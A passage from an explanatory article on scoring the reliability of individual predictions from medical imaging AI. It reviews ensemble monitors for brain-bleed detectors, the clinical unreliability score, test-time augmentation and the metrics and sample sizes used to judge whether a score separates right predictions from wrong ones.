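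Every scan with the same label and confidence receives the same Local Predictive Value. The measure can therefore correct misleading probabilities, but it cannot distinguish a wrong prediction from right ones with the same label and confidence. *Local Calibration* (2021) addresses this by averaging over cases with similar confidence and similar embeddings. The result is still a group average, and the paper states that measuring the reliability of an individual prediction is in general impossible.

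A hospital also needs to know which of the tool's earlier predictions were correct. Radiologists may check most of the scans labelled "bleeding" but rarely re-examine those the tool cleared. If the hospital counts every cleared scan without a later complaint as correct, its Local Predictive Values will be too high for cleared scans, which are the ones that could contain a missed bleed.

### What each method needs

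Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) argue in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* that clinicians need several kinds of information about each prediction, including calibrated confidence, warnings about unusual patients and relevant earlier cases. No single method here supplies all three, and a hospital's choice of method depends on what the vendor will share. In the table, "labelled local cases" are patients with known outcomes whose data the developers did not use for training, preferably from the hospital that will use the score.

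| Method | Training data | Retraining the primary model | Repeated runs per patient | Labelled local cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | No | No | No |
| Temperature scaling | No | No | No | Yes, to choose the temperature |
| Monte Carlo dropout | No | Only if the model lacks dropout layers | Yes, about ten | No |
| Deep ensemble | Yes, to train the members | Yes, once for each additional member | Yes, one per member | No |
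| Trust score | Yes, stored as embeddings | No | No, but a search for each patient | No |
| ConfidNet | Yes, to train the second network | No | No, but one run of the second network | Useful, because training errors may be few |
| Density and local fit | Yes, stored for use | No | No, but a search for each patient | Yes, to choose thresholds |
| relAI | Yes, to build the two extra models | No | No, but one run of each extra model | Yes, to choose thresholds |
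| Local and Credible Predictive Values | No | No | No | Yes, with enough cases near each confidence value |

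## Scoring a closed model from the outside

Most of the methods above need the primary model's weights, embeddings or training data. A hospital that buys a commercial tool usually gets none of these, because the vendor keeps the network secret and patient privacy limits the sharing of training records. *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (Le, Paschali and colleagues, 2026) notes that users of such products see a probability at best and sometimes only a label. If the head CT tool displays "no bleeding" without a probability, the radiologist cannot even use softmax confidence.

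The hospital can still see what goes into the tool and what comes out. It can run other software on the same scan and compare the answers, run the tool again on altered copies of the scan, or check the tool's past labels against reference labels. A group at Stanford has tried the first approach on tools that detect brain bleeds.

### Five networks beside a closed tool

In the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), five networks trained to detect bleeding each label every head CT in parallel with the primary model. The score is the percentage of the five that agree with the primary model's label, so it can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, a May preprint whose journal version appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* that October.

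The version of EMM that monitored the commercial tool was trained on 18,370 head CTs that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released for a 2019 competition. Of these scans, 41% showed bleeding. The larger of two sets of networks had two ResNets and three DenseNets, which are common designs for image recognition. All five started from weights learned on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. EMM needs no reference labels once it is running, but training it requires thousands of labelled scans.

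Fang and colleagues monitored two primary models. One, a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), outputs a label and the slices that look suspicious. Its vendor discloses neither its design nor its training data. The other was the open-source model that came second in the RSNA competition. They retrained it on half of the competition scans and trained the monitoring networks on the other half, to imitate a hospital where the monitor and primary model were trained on different patients. The test set was 2,919 head CTs from Stanford, 1,315 with bleeding and 1,604 without.

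### How often full agreement was wrong

The preprint gives these counts for the FDA-cleared model:

| Primary model's label | Agreement | Scans | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bleeding" | All five networks | 653 | 21 | 3% |
| "Bleeding" | Four or fewer | 190 | 39 | 21% |
| "No bleeding" | All five networks | 964 | 117 | 12% |
| "No bleeding" | Four or fewer | 1,112 | 415 | 37% |
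| Either | All five networks | 1,617 | 138 | 9% |
| Either | Four or fewer | 1,302 | 454 | 35% |

The preprint calls the groups "ICH positive" and "ICH negative" (ICH is intracranial haemorrhage). These terms must refer to the primary model's label, because the counts add up to the 1,315 scans with bleeding and 1,604 without only if they do.

Of the primary model's labels, 80% were correct. The share was 91% for labels with full agreement and 65% for the rest, so agreement helps predict whether a label is correct. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect label, the probability that only the correct one has full agreement, counting ties as half, is 0.70. Using all six levels of agreement might raise that somewhat.

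Of the 592 errors, 138 (23%) had full agreement, and 117 of these silent failures were missed bleeds. The preprint describes the 138 errors as 4% of cases, and Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* repeats this figure as a sign that the monitor rarely fails. That percentage is of all scans, most of which had correct labels.

How far a radiologist can rely on full agreement also depends on prevalence. In the test set, where 45% of scans had bleeding, about one in eight of the scans that all six models cleared contained a bleed. If the error rates stayed the same at a prevalence of 5%, only 0.9% of such scans would contain one, compared with 2.2% of all scans the primary model clears.

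The primary model was also weak on this test, finding only 783 of the 1,315 bleeds (60%). When the primary model misses so many, a monitor can help simply by detecting bleeds more accurately. Before paying for both, a hospital should ask how accurate the five networks are on their own.

### Warnings and what they would gain

Fang and colleagues turned agreement into three grades, after asking expert radiologists and looking at the primary model's accuracy at each level.

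| Primary model's label | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bleeding" | All five agree | Three or four agree | Two or fewer agree |
| "No bleeding" | All five agree | One to four agree | None agrees |

*Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, Carey's trade press report on the journal version, says the physician sees green, yellow or red. Only red counts as a flag. A scan that the primary model labels "no bleeding" turns red only if all five networks disagree, so a bleed that the primary model misses but four of the networks detect stays yellow.

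To estimate the benefit, Fang and colleagues resampled the scans to prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. They assumed that a radiologist who reviews a flagged scan always labels it correctly, and did not have radiologists read scans with the alerts. The accuracy gains are therefore an upper limit on what these flags could achieve. They also leave out the possibility that a false alarm on a correct "bleeding" label might persuade a tired reader to dismiss a real bleed.

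The published gains and false-alarm rates also have different denominators. The gain is the relative increase in the share of scans with a given label that are labeled correctly. At 5% prevalence, about 46% of "bleeding" labels were correct, and correcting the flagged ones would raise that to 63%, a relative gain of 38%. Carey quotes David Larson, one of the researchers, explaining the accuracies in the same way. But the false-alarm rates fit the other published numbers only if they are percentages of all scans. The last two columns below use the same denominator for both, based on the published rates and the primary model's error rates in the test.

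| Prevalence | Primary model's label | Published accuracy gain | Published false-alarm rate | Errors flagged per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | "Bleeding" | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| 15% | "Bleeding" | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 5 |
| 5% | "Bleeding" | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| 30% | "No bleeding" | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | "No bleeding" | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
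| 5% | "No bleeding" | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

For "bleeding" labels, the preprint reports that the gains substantially outweigh the false alarms at every prevalence. When both are calculated with the same denominator, this is clearly true at 5% prevalence, but at 30% about half the flags are wrong.

The preprint contradicts itself on "no bleeding" labels. It first reports a net benefit only at 30% prevalence, then states that at 15% and 5% the false alarms "did not exceed" the gains. At 5%, false alarms (1.4%) did exceed gains (0.41%), and at 15% the two were nearly equal. The second statement is probably a wording error, with a "not" added or left out. Later accounts support the first statement. Stanford Medicine writes that needless reviews outweighed the gains at lower prevalences, and the policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues,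 2026) reports that false alarms often do so.

Even so, comparing the two percentages gives an unnecessary second look the same weight as a missed bleed. At 5% prevalence, a radiologist would reread about 18 cleared scans to find 4 bleeds, and many radiologists would think that worthwhile.

The results a hospital should expect also depend on how common bleeding is among its scans. In the preprint's survey of 8,935 Stanford scans, bleeding was present in 6.5% of emergency scans, 9.1% of outpatient scans and 34.8% of inpatient scans. An emergency department like Stanford's should therefore expect results near those for 5% prevalence, where most flags on cleared scans are false alarms. Stanford Medicine's summary suggests the opposite, and the preprint's results and both news accounts associate 30% prevalence with emergency departments and 5% with outpatients.

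The published rates imply that the flags caught about 19 of the 60 wrong "bleeding" labels and roughly 100 of the 532 missed bleeds in the original test set, or about a fifth of all errors. Nearly a quarter of the errors were graded green. The other unflagged errors were yellow, which gives the radiologist no reason to change what she does.

The figures that Carey and Stanford Medicine quote from the journal version match the preprint where they overlap. Both give a top gain of about 38% with false alarms below 1% for "bleeding" labels, and Carey gives the same baseline accuracies of 93% and 98% for "no bleeding" labels. Stanford Medicine mistakenly attributes the 38% to "images containing an intracranial hemorrhage". The figure refers to scans that the primary model labelled "bleeding", many of which contained no hemorrhage.

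### How many networks, and how much data

A hospital that builds its own monitor has to decide how many networks to train and how many scans to label. Fang and colleagues varied both and measured how well the monitor detected errors across all possible thresholds. One measure, which combines the share of errors flagged with the share of flags that were right, rose from one network to four and then levelled off. Another, of how well the monitor recognises correct labels, kept improving up to five. They recommend starting with four or five networks.

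They also trained the networks on 918, 4,592, 9,185 or all 18,370 scans. More data generally helped, though the preprint reports the benefit began to level off after about 10,000 scans. Carey's account of the journal version reports near-optimal performance at only 4,592 scans, and the policy brief also puts it at about a quarter of the data. The lower number would make a monitor much cheaper to build, but a hospital should test it on its own scans before relying on it.

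Large networks trained on all the data usually did best, and large networks trained on 918 scans did worst. But at 5% prevalence, small networks trained on 918 scans did best. Fang and colleagues suggest that the large networks had adapted too closely to the 41% prevalence of the training set. They did not train on sets with different prevalences to test that explanation.

### Why the monitor and the model miss the same bleeds

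If each of the five networks missed one bleed in five, independently of the others, all five would miss the same bleed about once in 3,000. In the test, all five missed 117 of the 532 bleeds that the primary model had missed, or 22%, which is too many to be plausibly explained by independent mistakes.

One cause is that some scans are difficult for every network. A bleed of a few millimetres, for example, leaves little to detect. When Fang and colleagues examined the errors with full agreement, they mostly found extremely subtle bleeds and features that closely resembled bleeding, such as calcification or tumours. In a separate analysis of 281 scans with detailed annotations, the volume of the bleed was by far the strongest predictor of full agreement on scans with bleeding. Full agreement is therefore most likely on large bleeds, which the radiologist is most likely to see without help.

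*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how products from different companies can also make correlated errors because they were trained on the same public dataset or built from the same pretrained model. The RSNA scans are one such dataset, and Fang and colleagues do not know whether the FDA-cleared model was trained on them. If it was, mistakes in the RSNA labels could have affected all six models.

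Using networks of different designs helps less than one might hope. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) found that image classifiers that had learned many of the same features also shared many errors, but that some pairs with few features in common made the same mistakes anyway. A formula for the effective size of a group of models shows what such overlap costs:

effective size = M / (1 + (M − 1) × ρ)

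M is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their failures. Five models count as five if their failures are uncorrelated, as 1.7 if the correlation is 0.5, and as one if it is 1.

In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to networks that outline structures such as polyps, brain tumours and the optic disc. They assembled groups of four from different pretrained networks and counted the worst third of outlines as failures. The average effective size of a group ranged from 1.56 to 2.92, depending on the task. Networks from the same design family were more alike than networks from different families. This is a concern for EMM, whose five networks come from only two families and share the same starting data. But outlining a polyp is a different task from detecting a bleed, so these effective sizes do not apply to EMM.

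Commercial systems show the same pattern. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave 32 difficult patient cases to seven AI systems that process both images and text. All seven missed the same hidden second fracture on one hip X-ray, and on 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases most of them chose the same wrong answer. The paper concludes that "asking a second vendor is not really a second opinion". That may be too strong for routine scans, because the paper tested edge cases, where shared failure is most likely. A fairer test would run several products on consecutive patients and count the errors they have in common. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) collected the kind of data this test needs by running three commercial bleed detectors on the same 4,027 consecutive head CTs from a Swedish emergency hospital.

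Asking the same model several times is an even weaker check. According to *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026), repeated answers expose an error only if the error is partly random. A model that relies on a pattern in its training data will give the same wrong answer every time. The paper's test replaces the patient's image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one to see whether the answer changes. A hospital could run the same test on a closed product. If the answer stays the same without the patient's image, it did not depend on that image.

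Shared errors may also fall unevenly on patients. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined two models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using 656 photographs with biopsy results. The rate at which both models failed was 8.2% higher than expected from independent errors for the darkest skin tones, and 1.5% lower for the lightest. If one of these models monitored the other, its agreement would be least trustworthy for patients with dark skin. In their policy brief, Fang and colleagues report that EMM's performance also differed by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were rare in the training data or differed between training and testing. The brief does not give the size of these differences, so a hospital should ask for them.

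Cases that are hard for radiologists also tend to be hard for the machines. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports this for lesions in screening mammography, and the policy brief notes that EMM's own errors tend to come from scans that challenge human readers. So the assumption that a radiologist corrects every flagged error is least safe for subtle bleeds. Fang and colleagues propose training future monitors on artificial scans of difficult cases, which might reduce the overlap, but they have not tried it.

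### The unreliability score of 2020

*Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* (Myers, Ng and colleagues, 2020), published five years before EMM, also compares a model with a second opinion, but obtains that opinion without training another network or collecting scans. Its score is for models that estimate a risk from a patient's characteristics. Calculating the score requires the risk model's output and a statistical summary of its training data, which developers can share more easily than patient records.

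The summary consists of averages and covariances, which show how the characteristics vary together, for two groups of training patients: those who had the outcome and those who did not. From each group's summary, Myers and colleagues generated at least a million artificial patients, assuming that the characteristics follow a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve for several variables at once. They ran all the artificial patients through the risk model. They could then see how much more often the model gives a particular estimate to patients with the outcome than to patients without it. If that ratio is β and the prevalence is π, Bayes' rule gives the second estimate, and the unreliability score U is its distance from the model's own:

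second estimate = πβ / (πβ + 1 − π)

U = | second estimate − model's estimate |

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of death, 7% of all patients die, and an estimate of 30% is ten times as common among patients who die as among those who survive. The second estimate is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.93), or 43%, and U is 0.13.

In this version of the score, every patient with the same estimated risk gets the same U, because β depends only on the model's estimate. Myers and colleagues first defined a version that uses the patient's own characteristics, then switched to this one because it was easier to compute. The version they tested is closer to a calibration check by simulation than to a judgement about one patient. It can show that estimates near 30% are untrustworthy, but not that one patient's 30% estimate is less trustworthy than another's.

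They tested it on the Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events (GRACE), which covers patients treated for heart attacks and related conditions at 94 hospitals in 14 countries. The GRACE score estimates the risk of death within six months. They took the summary from the 13,777 patients whose data were used to develop the GRACE score and tested U on another 29,286, of whom 7.0% died.

The GRACE score was well calibrated in the half of patients with lower U. In the other half, it overestimated the risk and was slightly less accurate. In the 1% with the highest U, it underestimated the risk and its c-statistic was much lower. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between estimate and outcome, was also worse in that group, even after adjustment for the group's death rate. Since U has no sign, a clinician who sees a high value doesn't know whether the true risk is higher or lower than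 the estimate, though the developers could easily show the direction.

Part of the drop in performance probably occurs because selecting patients by U means selecting them by estimated risk, and any model ranks patients less well when their estimated risks are similar. The small p-values are not very informative because they come from 100 overlapping random draws from the same patients. The miscalibration is better evidence that U identifies a real problem.

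A second test used a model that predicts strokes in hospital, with 16,618 patients and 85 strokes. The model again underestimated the risk for the 1% of patients with the highest U and ranked their risk less accurately, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant. With so few strokes, a group that small can contain only a handful of them.

Myers and colleagues also compared U with the trust score, the ratio of distances to training cases described earlier. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the score, had reported that it consistently identified right and wrong classifications better than the classifier's own confidence. It was much less useful on GRACE. The model underestimated the risk for the 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores, but its adjusted error and c-statistic were about the same for them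 as for everyone else. The stroke model had a lower average error and a higher c-statistic for the patients with the lowest trust scores than for the rest.

The trust score may be poorly suited to this task. It was designed for labels. When 93% of patients survive, a low score may mean little more than that a patient resembles some who died. The comparison also comes from the team that developed the competing score.

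Myers and colleagues advise gathering more information when U exceeds 0.11 for a GRACE prediction, the cut-off for the top 1%. They warn that a low U does not show that a prediction is sound. If a patient's recorded characteristics are poor predictors of whether he will die, the model and the second estimate can agree perfectly and both be useless. EMM has the same weakness when all five networks miss the same bleed. Both of Myers and colleagues' test groups came from the GRACE registry, and there appears to be no independent replication of their results.

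### Altered scans and local labels

Le and colleagues, several of whom also worked on EMM, replace the second opinion with repeated runs of the closed model. They make 18 altered copies of each scan by applying six changes at three strengths each: rotation, scaling, shearing, noise, motion blur and the effect of a lower radiation dose. They run the closed model on the original and the copies, and use a weighted average of the 19 probabilities as the new confidence. The weights are chosen on labelled scans.

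For pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, the expected calibration error fell from 0.239 to 0.109, and for brain bleeds it fell from 0.051 to 0.029. The c-statistics hardly changed. The original model's c-statistic for pulmonary embolism was only 0.65, so it remained a poor detector, though its confidence was better calibrated. Le and colleagues did not measure whether the new confidence was lower for wrong labels than for right ones.

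Le and colleagues classify temperature scaling as a method that needs access to the model's internals, but a hospital that can see the probabilities can use their logarithms in place of the logits and get the same result. On brain bleeds, temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.032, nearly as low as the 18 copies did. A hospital could try it first because it needs no extra runs, although it did not help with pulmonary embolism. Le and colleagues used their own models as stand-ins for commercial products. If a commercial tool displays only a label, their method has nothing to average, but a hospital could still count how often the label changes between copies.

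For such tools, local reference labels may be the best remaining source of information. Yu, Wang and colleagues studied three models that state whether findings such as fluid around the lungs are present on a chest X-ray (*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, 2026). They used three collections of X-rays from the United States and Spain, treating each in turn as the hospital adopting the model. They used 25 to 200 labelled judgements from that hospital to estimate how often a "present" or "absent" answer for each finding matched the reference. One of the best methods combined the local counts with a starting value from a larger pool of cases, much as the Credible Predictive Value does.

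The error rates differed between hospitals even for the same finding, so a vendor's figures from elsewhere are a poor substitute for local ones. Simple methods had a Brier score of about 0.085, better than the roughly 0.108 of a procedure that tried to pick the best of seven. The uncertainty intervals were too narrow, and those meant to contain the result 95% of the time contained it only 87% of the time.

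The radiologist would learn from this how often "no fluid" is right at her hospital, but the figure would be the same for every patient with that label. Yu and colleagues also measured agreement with labels that software had extracted from written reports, so any mistakes in those reports affect their estimates.

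## Testing whether a score separates right predictions from wrong ones

A hospital can test any of these scores, even one from a closed product, if it has enough labelled local cases that the model has not seen. It marks each prediction right or wrong, then computes the measures below for all cases and again for each patient group and each predicted label. It also examines the wrong predictions with the highest scores.

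### Collecting and marking the cases

The hospital should use consecutive patients or a random sample of them, because a teaching collection of interesting scans has a different prevalence and error rate. The developers must not have used these cases to train the model, fit a temperature or choose a threshold. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), for instance, kept a separate part of its images just for choosing thresholds. The sample must also include scans that the CT tool cleared, which radiologists would not otherwise reread. Whoever sets the reference label should not know the tool's label or score, since either could sway a borderline reading.

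The hospital then marks each label right or wrong at the threshold it will use in practice. Raising the CT tool's threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 would correct some wrong "bleeding" labels but also cause some missed bleeds, so the score would be tested on a different set of errors.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, criticise researchers who promise to catch a model's mistakes but only test whether a score separates unusual images from ordinary ones. In such a test, a score does better if it flags an unusual scan that the model labelled correctly, or doesn't flag an ordinary scan that the model labelled wrongly.

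### Measures of calibration

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort predictions into groups with similar confidence. They take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × | accuracy in group − mean confidence in group |

Suppose 800 of the CT tool's 1,000 test labels have a mean confidence of 0.98, and 776 of them (97%) are right. The other 200 have a mean confidence of 0.90, and 169 (84.5%) are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.055, or 0.019.

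The result depends on how the scores are grouped. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which tests confidence scores for image classifiers, uses 15 groups of equal width. If a tool is accurate, most of its labels may fall into the top group, which runs from 0.93 to 1, and overconfidence about some of them can cancel out underconfidence about others.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one:

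Brier score = sum of (confidence − result)² / all cases

Lower is better for both measures. Some papers, including the one by Jaeger and colleagues, add up the squared differences for every possible answer, which doubles the Brier score when there are two answers. Buyers should therefore check that two vendors used the same version before comparing their Brier scores. Neither measure works for a score that isn't a probability, such as the trust score.

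### Measures of error ranking

The error-detection AUROC works for any score, because it uses only the order of the cases. It compares every right prediction with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right prediction has the higher score + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The CT tool's 945 right labels and 55 wrong ones form 51,975 pairs of one right and one wrong label. If the right label has the higher score in three quarters of these pairs and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.75.

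Bernhardt and colleagues also report the false positive rate at 80% detection. The name is confusing because they count right predictions as the positives, so "80% detection" means that 80% of right predictions pass the threshold:

false positive rate at 80% detection = wrong predictions that pass the threshold / all wrong predictions

The false-positive rate at an 80% true-positive rate is the share of errors a hospital would miss if it set the threshold so that 80% of right predictions passed. For the CT tool, 756 of the 945 right labels would pass. If 22 of the 55 wrong labels also passed, the rate would be 40%. The radiologist would reread the other 222 scans and find 33 errors, missing 22. Another team might count errors as the positives and report the share of right predictions a hospital must flag to catch 80% of the errors. The two rates measure different things, so a buyer needs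 to know which one the vendor means.

### Good calibration with poor error ranking, and the reverse

In one of the two extreme cases described earlier for the CT tool, all 1,000 labels have a confidence of 0.945. The ECE is 0, but the error-detection AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is tied. In the other case, every right label has a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong label has 0.98. The AUROC is 1, but the ECE is 0.044 if both values fall into the same group. The Brier score is also slightly worse in this case, at 0.053 compared with 0.052, even though the confidence values identify every error. Because the Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, a good Brier score doesn't show that confidence values can find errors.

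Bernhardt and colleagues show the difference by simulating 10,000 predictions from two models that always give the same label as each other. Each prediction has its own chance of being right, from 0 to 1. Model 1 displays that chance as its confidence. Model 2 displays 0.9 plus a tenth of that chance, so its confidence never falls below 0.9, although only about half its labels are right. The ECE was 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2, but the AUROC was 0.82 for both because they rank the predictions in the same order.

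Model 1 is perfectly calibrated by design, so its ECE of 0.02 comes entirely from chance. Chance alone produces larger values in small tests. Model 1 displays the exact chance that each label is right, so no score using the same information could rank the labels better. Its AUROC is still only 0.82, because some labels with a 90% chance of being right are wrong and some with a 30% chance are right.

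An AUROC well below 1 can therefore have causes other than a poor score. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) divides the shortfall from a perfect ranking into five parts: inherently ambiguous cases, a model too weak for the task, poor ordering of cases, chance variation from a finite test set, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. A better score mainly improves the ordering. The analysis also confirms that rescaling confidence rarely improves it.

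A vendor can report good calibration without mentioning error ranking, and research papers often do the same. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports that studies of calibration usually leave out risk-coverage analysis, while studies of referral rarely check whether the confidence scores are calibrated.

### The risk-coverage curve

A hospital that withholds the least certain answers wants to know how many errors remain in the rest. The risk-coverage curve shows this for every possible threshold. Testers sort the N cases from the highest score to the lowest, and for each k from 1 to N compute the error rate among the top k:

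R(k) = wrong predictions among the top k / k

They plot R(k) against the answered share, k/N. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average of these error rates:

AURC = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)) / N

In the Stanford test of the five-network monitor for brain bleeds, the primary model's error rate was 20% across all scans. If the hospital had used only the labels with full agreement, it would have had answers for 55% of scans, with an error rate of 9%. These results are two points on the curve of error rate against the share of scans answered.

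That monitor has only six possible scores, so hundreds of scans are tied, and R(k) depends on how the software orders tied scans. ShiftGuard averages R(k) over all possible orders of these scans. Jaeger and colleagues found earlier code that added noise to the result by treating each tied case as a separate step, and they published a corrected version.

According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), AURC estimates the expected error rate when someone picks at random what share of cases the model answers. No hospital would pick the share that way, but researchers use AURC because they want one number that doesn't depend on a particular threshold.

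### Whether one number should cover both model and score

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) falls when the score is better at separating errors from correct predictions, but it also falls when the model makes fewer errors. Bernhardt and colleagues criticize AURC for this. An ensemble is typically more accurate than a single network, so its risk-coverage curve is lower even if the ensemble is no better at detecting its own errors.

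A tool's error rate can have a large effect on its AURC. If the error rate is e and the tool's score ranks every error below every correct prediction, the AURC is e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). A tool that is wrong 42% of the time therefore has an AURC of 0.104 even with a perfect ranking. A tool that is wrong 10% of the time and has random scores gets a slightly better AURC of 0.10. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, corrects for the error rate by rescaling AURC so that 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one.

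Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure because it judges the model and the score together. Both matter, since preventing errors and detecting them each reduce silent failures. Some methods, such as training with dropout, change the model's predictions, so each method has its own set of errors to detect. A method can then raise the AUROC by making the model worse. Suppose the CT tool's AUROC is 0.75 on its 55 errors, and a retrained version makes the same errors plus 55 new ones that all score lower than any right label. The AUROC would rise to about 0.88 even though the number of errors doubled.

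Which argument applies depends on what the hospital is choosing. If it already owns a tool and is comparing scores that leave the tool's labels unchanged, every score is tested on the same errors, so error-detection AUROC compares them fairly. If it is choosing between complete products, it also needs to know how many errors each product makes. Reporting accuracy alongside AUROC would show this, though the hospital would have to decide how to weigh the two.

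Two years later, the same research group found a different fault in AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. An error ranked first counts in every R(k) and makes the error rate 100% at k = 1. In a test of 1,000 cases, it adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error ranked halfway down.

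They propose the AUGRC, the area under a "generalized" risk-coverage curve. It divides the errors among answered cases by all cases, including those the hospital withholds. With that change, an error in first place counts only twice as much as one halfway down. The AUGRC is the chance that a randomly chosen prediction is wrong and also outranks another randomly chosen one, and it follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

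AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

The next table compares two scores for the same ten predictions, two of which are wrong.

| | Ranks of the two errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score X | 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Score Y | 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

AURC makes score X look twice as bad as score Y, although both rank errors no better than chance overall. Rescaling AURC doesn't help, because X would then look worse than random and Y better than random.

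Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On one set of everyday photographs, AURC rated a method with lower accuracy and worse error ranking above a better one, because the better method made a few errors with very high scores. The photographs behind those errors were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the reference labels.

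Bernhardt and colleagues' objection also applies to AUGRC, which combines the model's accuracy with the quality of the score. A tool that is wrong 32% of the time with a perfect score has an AUGRC of about 0.05, as does one that is wrong 10% of the time with a random score. When the labels are fixed, AUGRC ranks scores in the same order as AUROC, so a hospital comparing scores for one tool gains nothing by switching from AUROC to AUGRC.

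Even with an area measure, the hospital needs to check the error rate at the answered share it plans to use, because the better score can depend on that share. If the hospital answered only the top three of the ten cases, there would be one error with score X and none with score Y. If it answered eight, there would be one with X and two with Y. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) found such a reversal with Monte Carlo dropout. ShiftGuard reports the error rate at answered shares of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% as well as the area.

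These measures also treat every error alike. AURC does not change if a missed bleed and a false alarm swap places in the ranking. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models, proves that AURC can rank one system higher while a measure that accounts for the harm of each error ranks the other higher. The CT tool's buyer should therefore count missed bleeds separately. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes extending AURC to systems with two scores, one for likely errors and one for unusual images. The extended measure uses the best possible pair of thresholds, so the result is never worse than ordinary AURC, but a hospital that has to fix its thresholds in advance may do less well.

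### How many cases the test needs

Suppose a vendor claims that labels marked "high reliability" are 95% accurate, and the hospital wants to check this to within 2 percentage points. For an accuracy p and a margin d, the usual formula for a 95% interval gives

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d² = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456

All 456 cases must come from the high-reliability group, and about 23 of them would be wrong. If half of all labels are in that group, the hospital has to label about 900 cases in total. A margin of 1 point would require 1,825 cases from that group. Even if a smaller test found no errors among 60 high-reliability labels, the true error rate could still be almost 5%.

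The precision of error-ranking measures depends mostly on the number of errors, and an accurate model makes few. If the CT tool's AUROC is 0.75 on its 55 errors, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 0.83. Adding 10,000 correct predictions would barely narrow it. For the ten missed bleeds alone, the same AUROC would have an interval from about 0.57 to 0.93, a range from almost useless to excellent.

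Statisticians have faced the same problem with clinical prediction models, where the scarce cases are patients who have the outcome. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset and concluded that a validation needs at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. In a test of a reliability score, the scarce cases are the model's errors. The rule gives a reasonable first estimate for such a test, although it was not designed for one. At the CT tool's error rate of 5.5%, a hospital would need about 1,800 scans to find 100 errors and 3,600 to find 200. It would need about 10,000 to find 100 missed bleeds.

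*External validation of clinical prediction models* (2021) mentions a stricter preference for more than 250 cases with the outcome and 250 without, but found that simulating the planned study gave more reliable sample sizes than any such rule. A hospital can run this kind of simulation by assuming an error rate and an AUROC, generating many artificial tests of a given size, and measuring how much the results vary.

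Assessing calibration also requires large samples. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (2024) shows 100 simulated calibration curves for a covid-19 model, each from 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. The curves vary widely even though the model is perfectly calibrated in the simulation. The Pap smear paper similarly warns that AURC can be biased as well as variable in a dataset like its own, which has 917 images.

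Hospitals may label mainly low-score cases because errors are easier to find there. This gives a good estimate of how many flags are correct, but little information about silent failures, which are all in the high-score group.

### Repeating the test by label and by patient group

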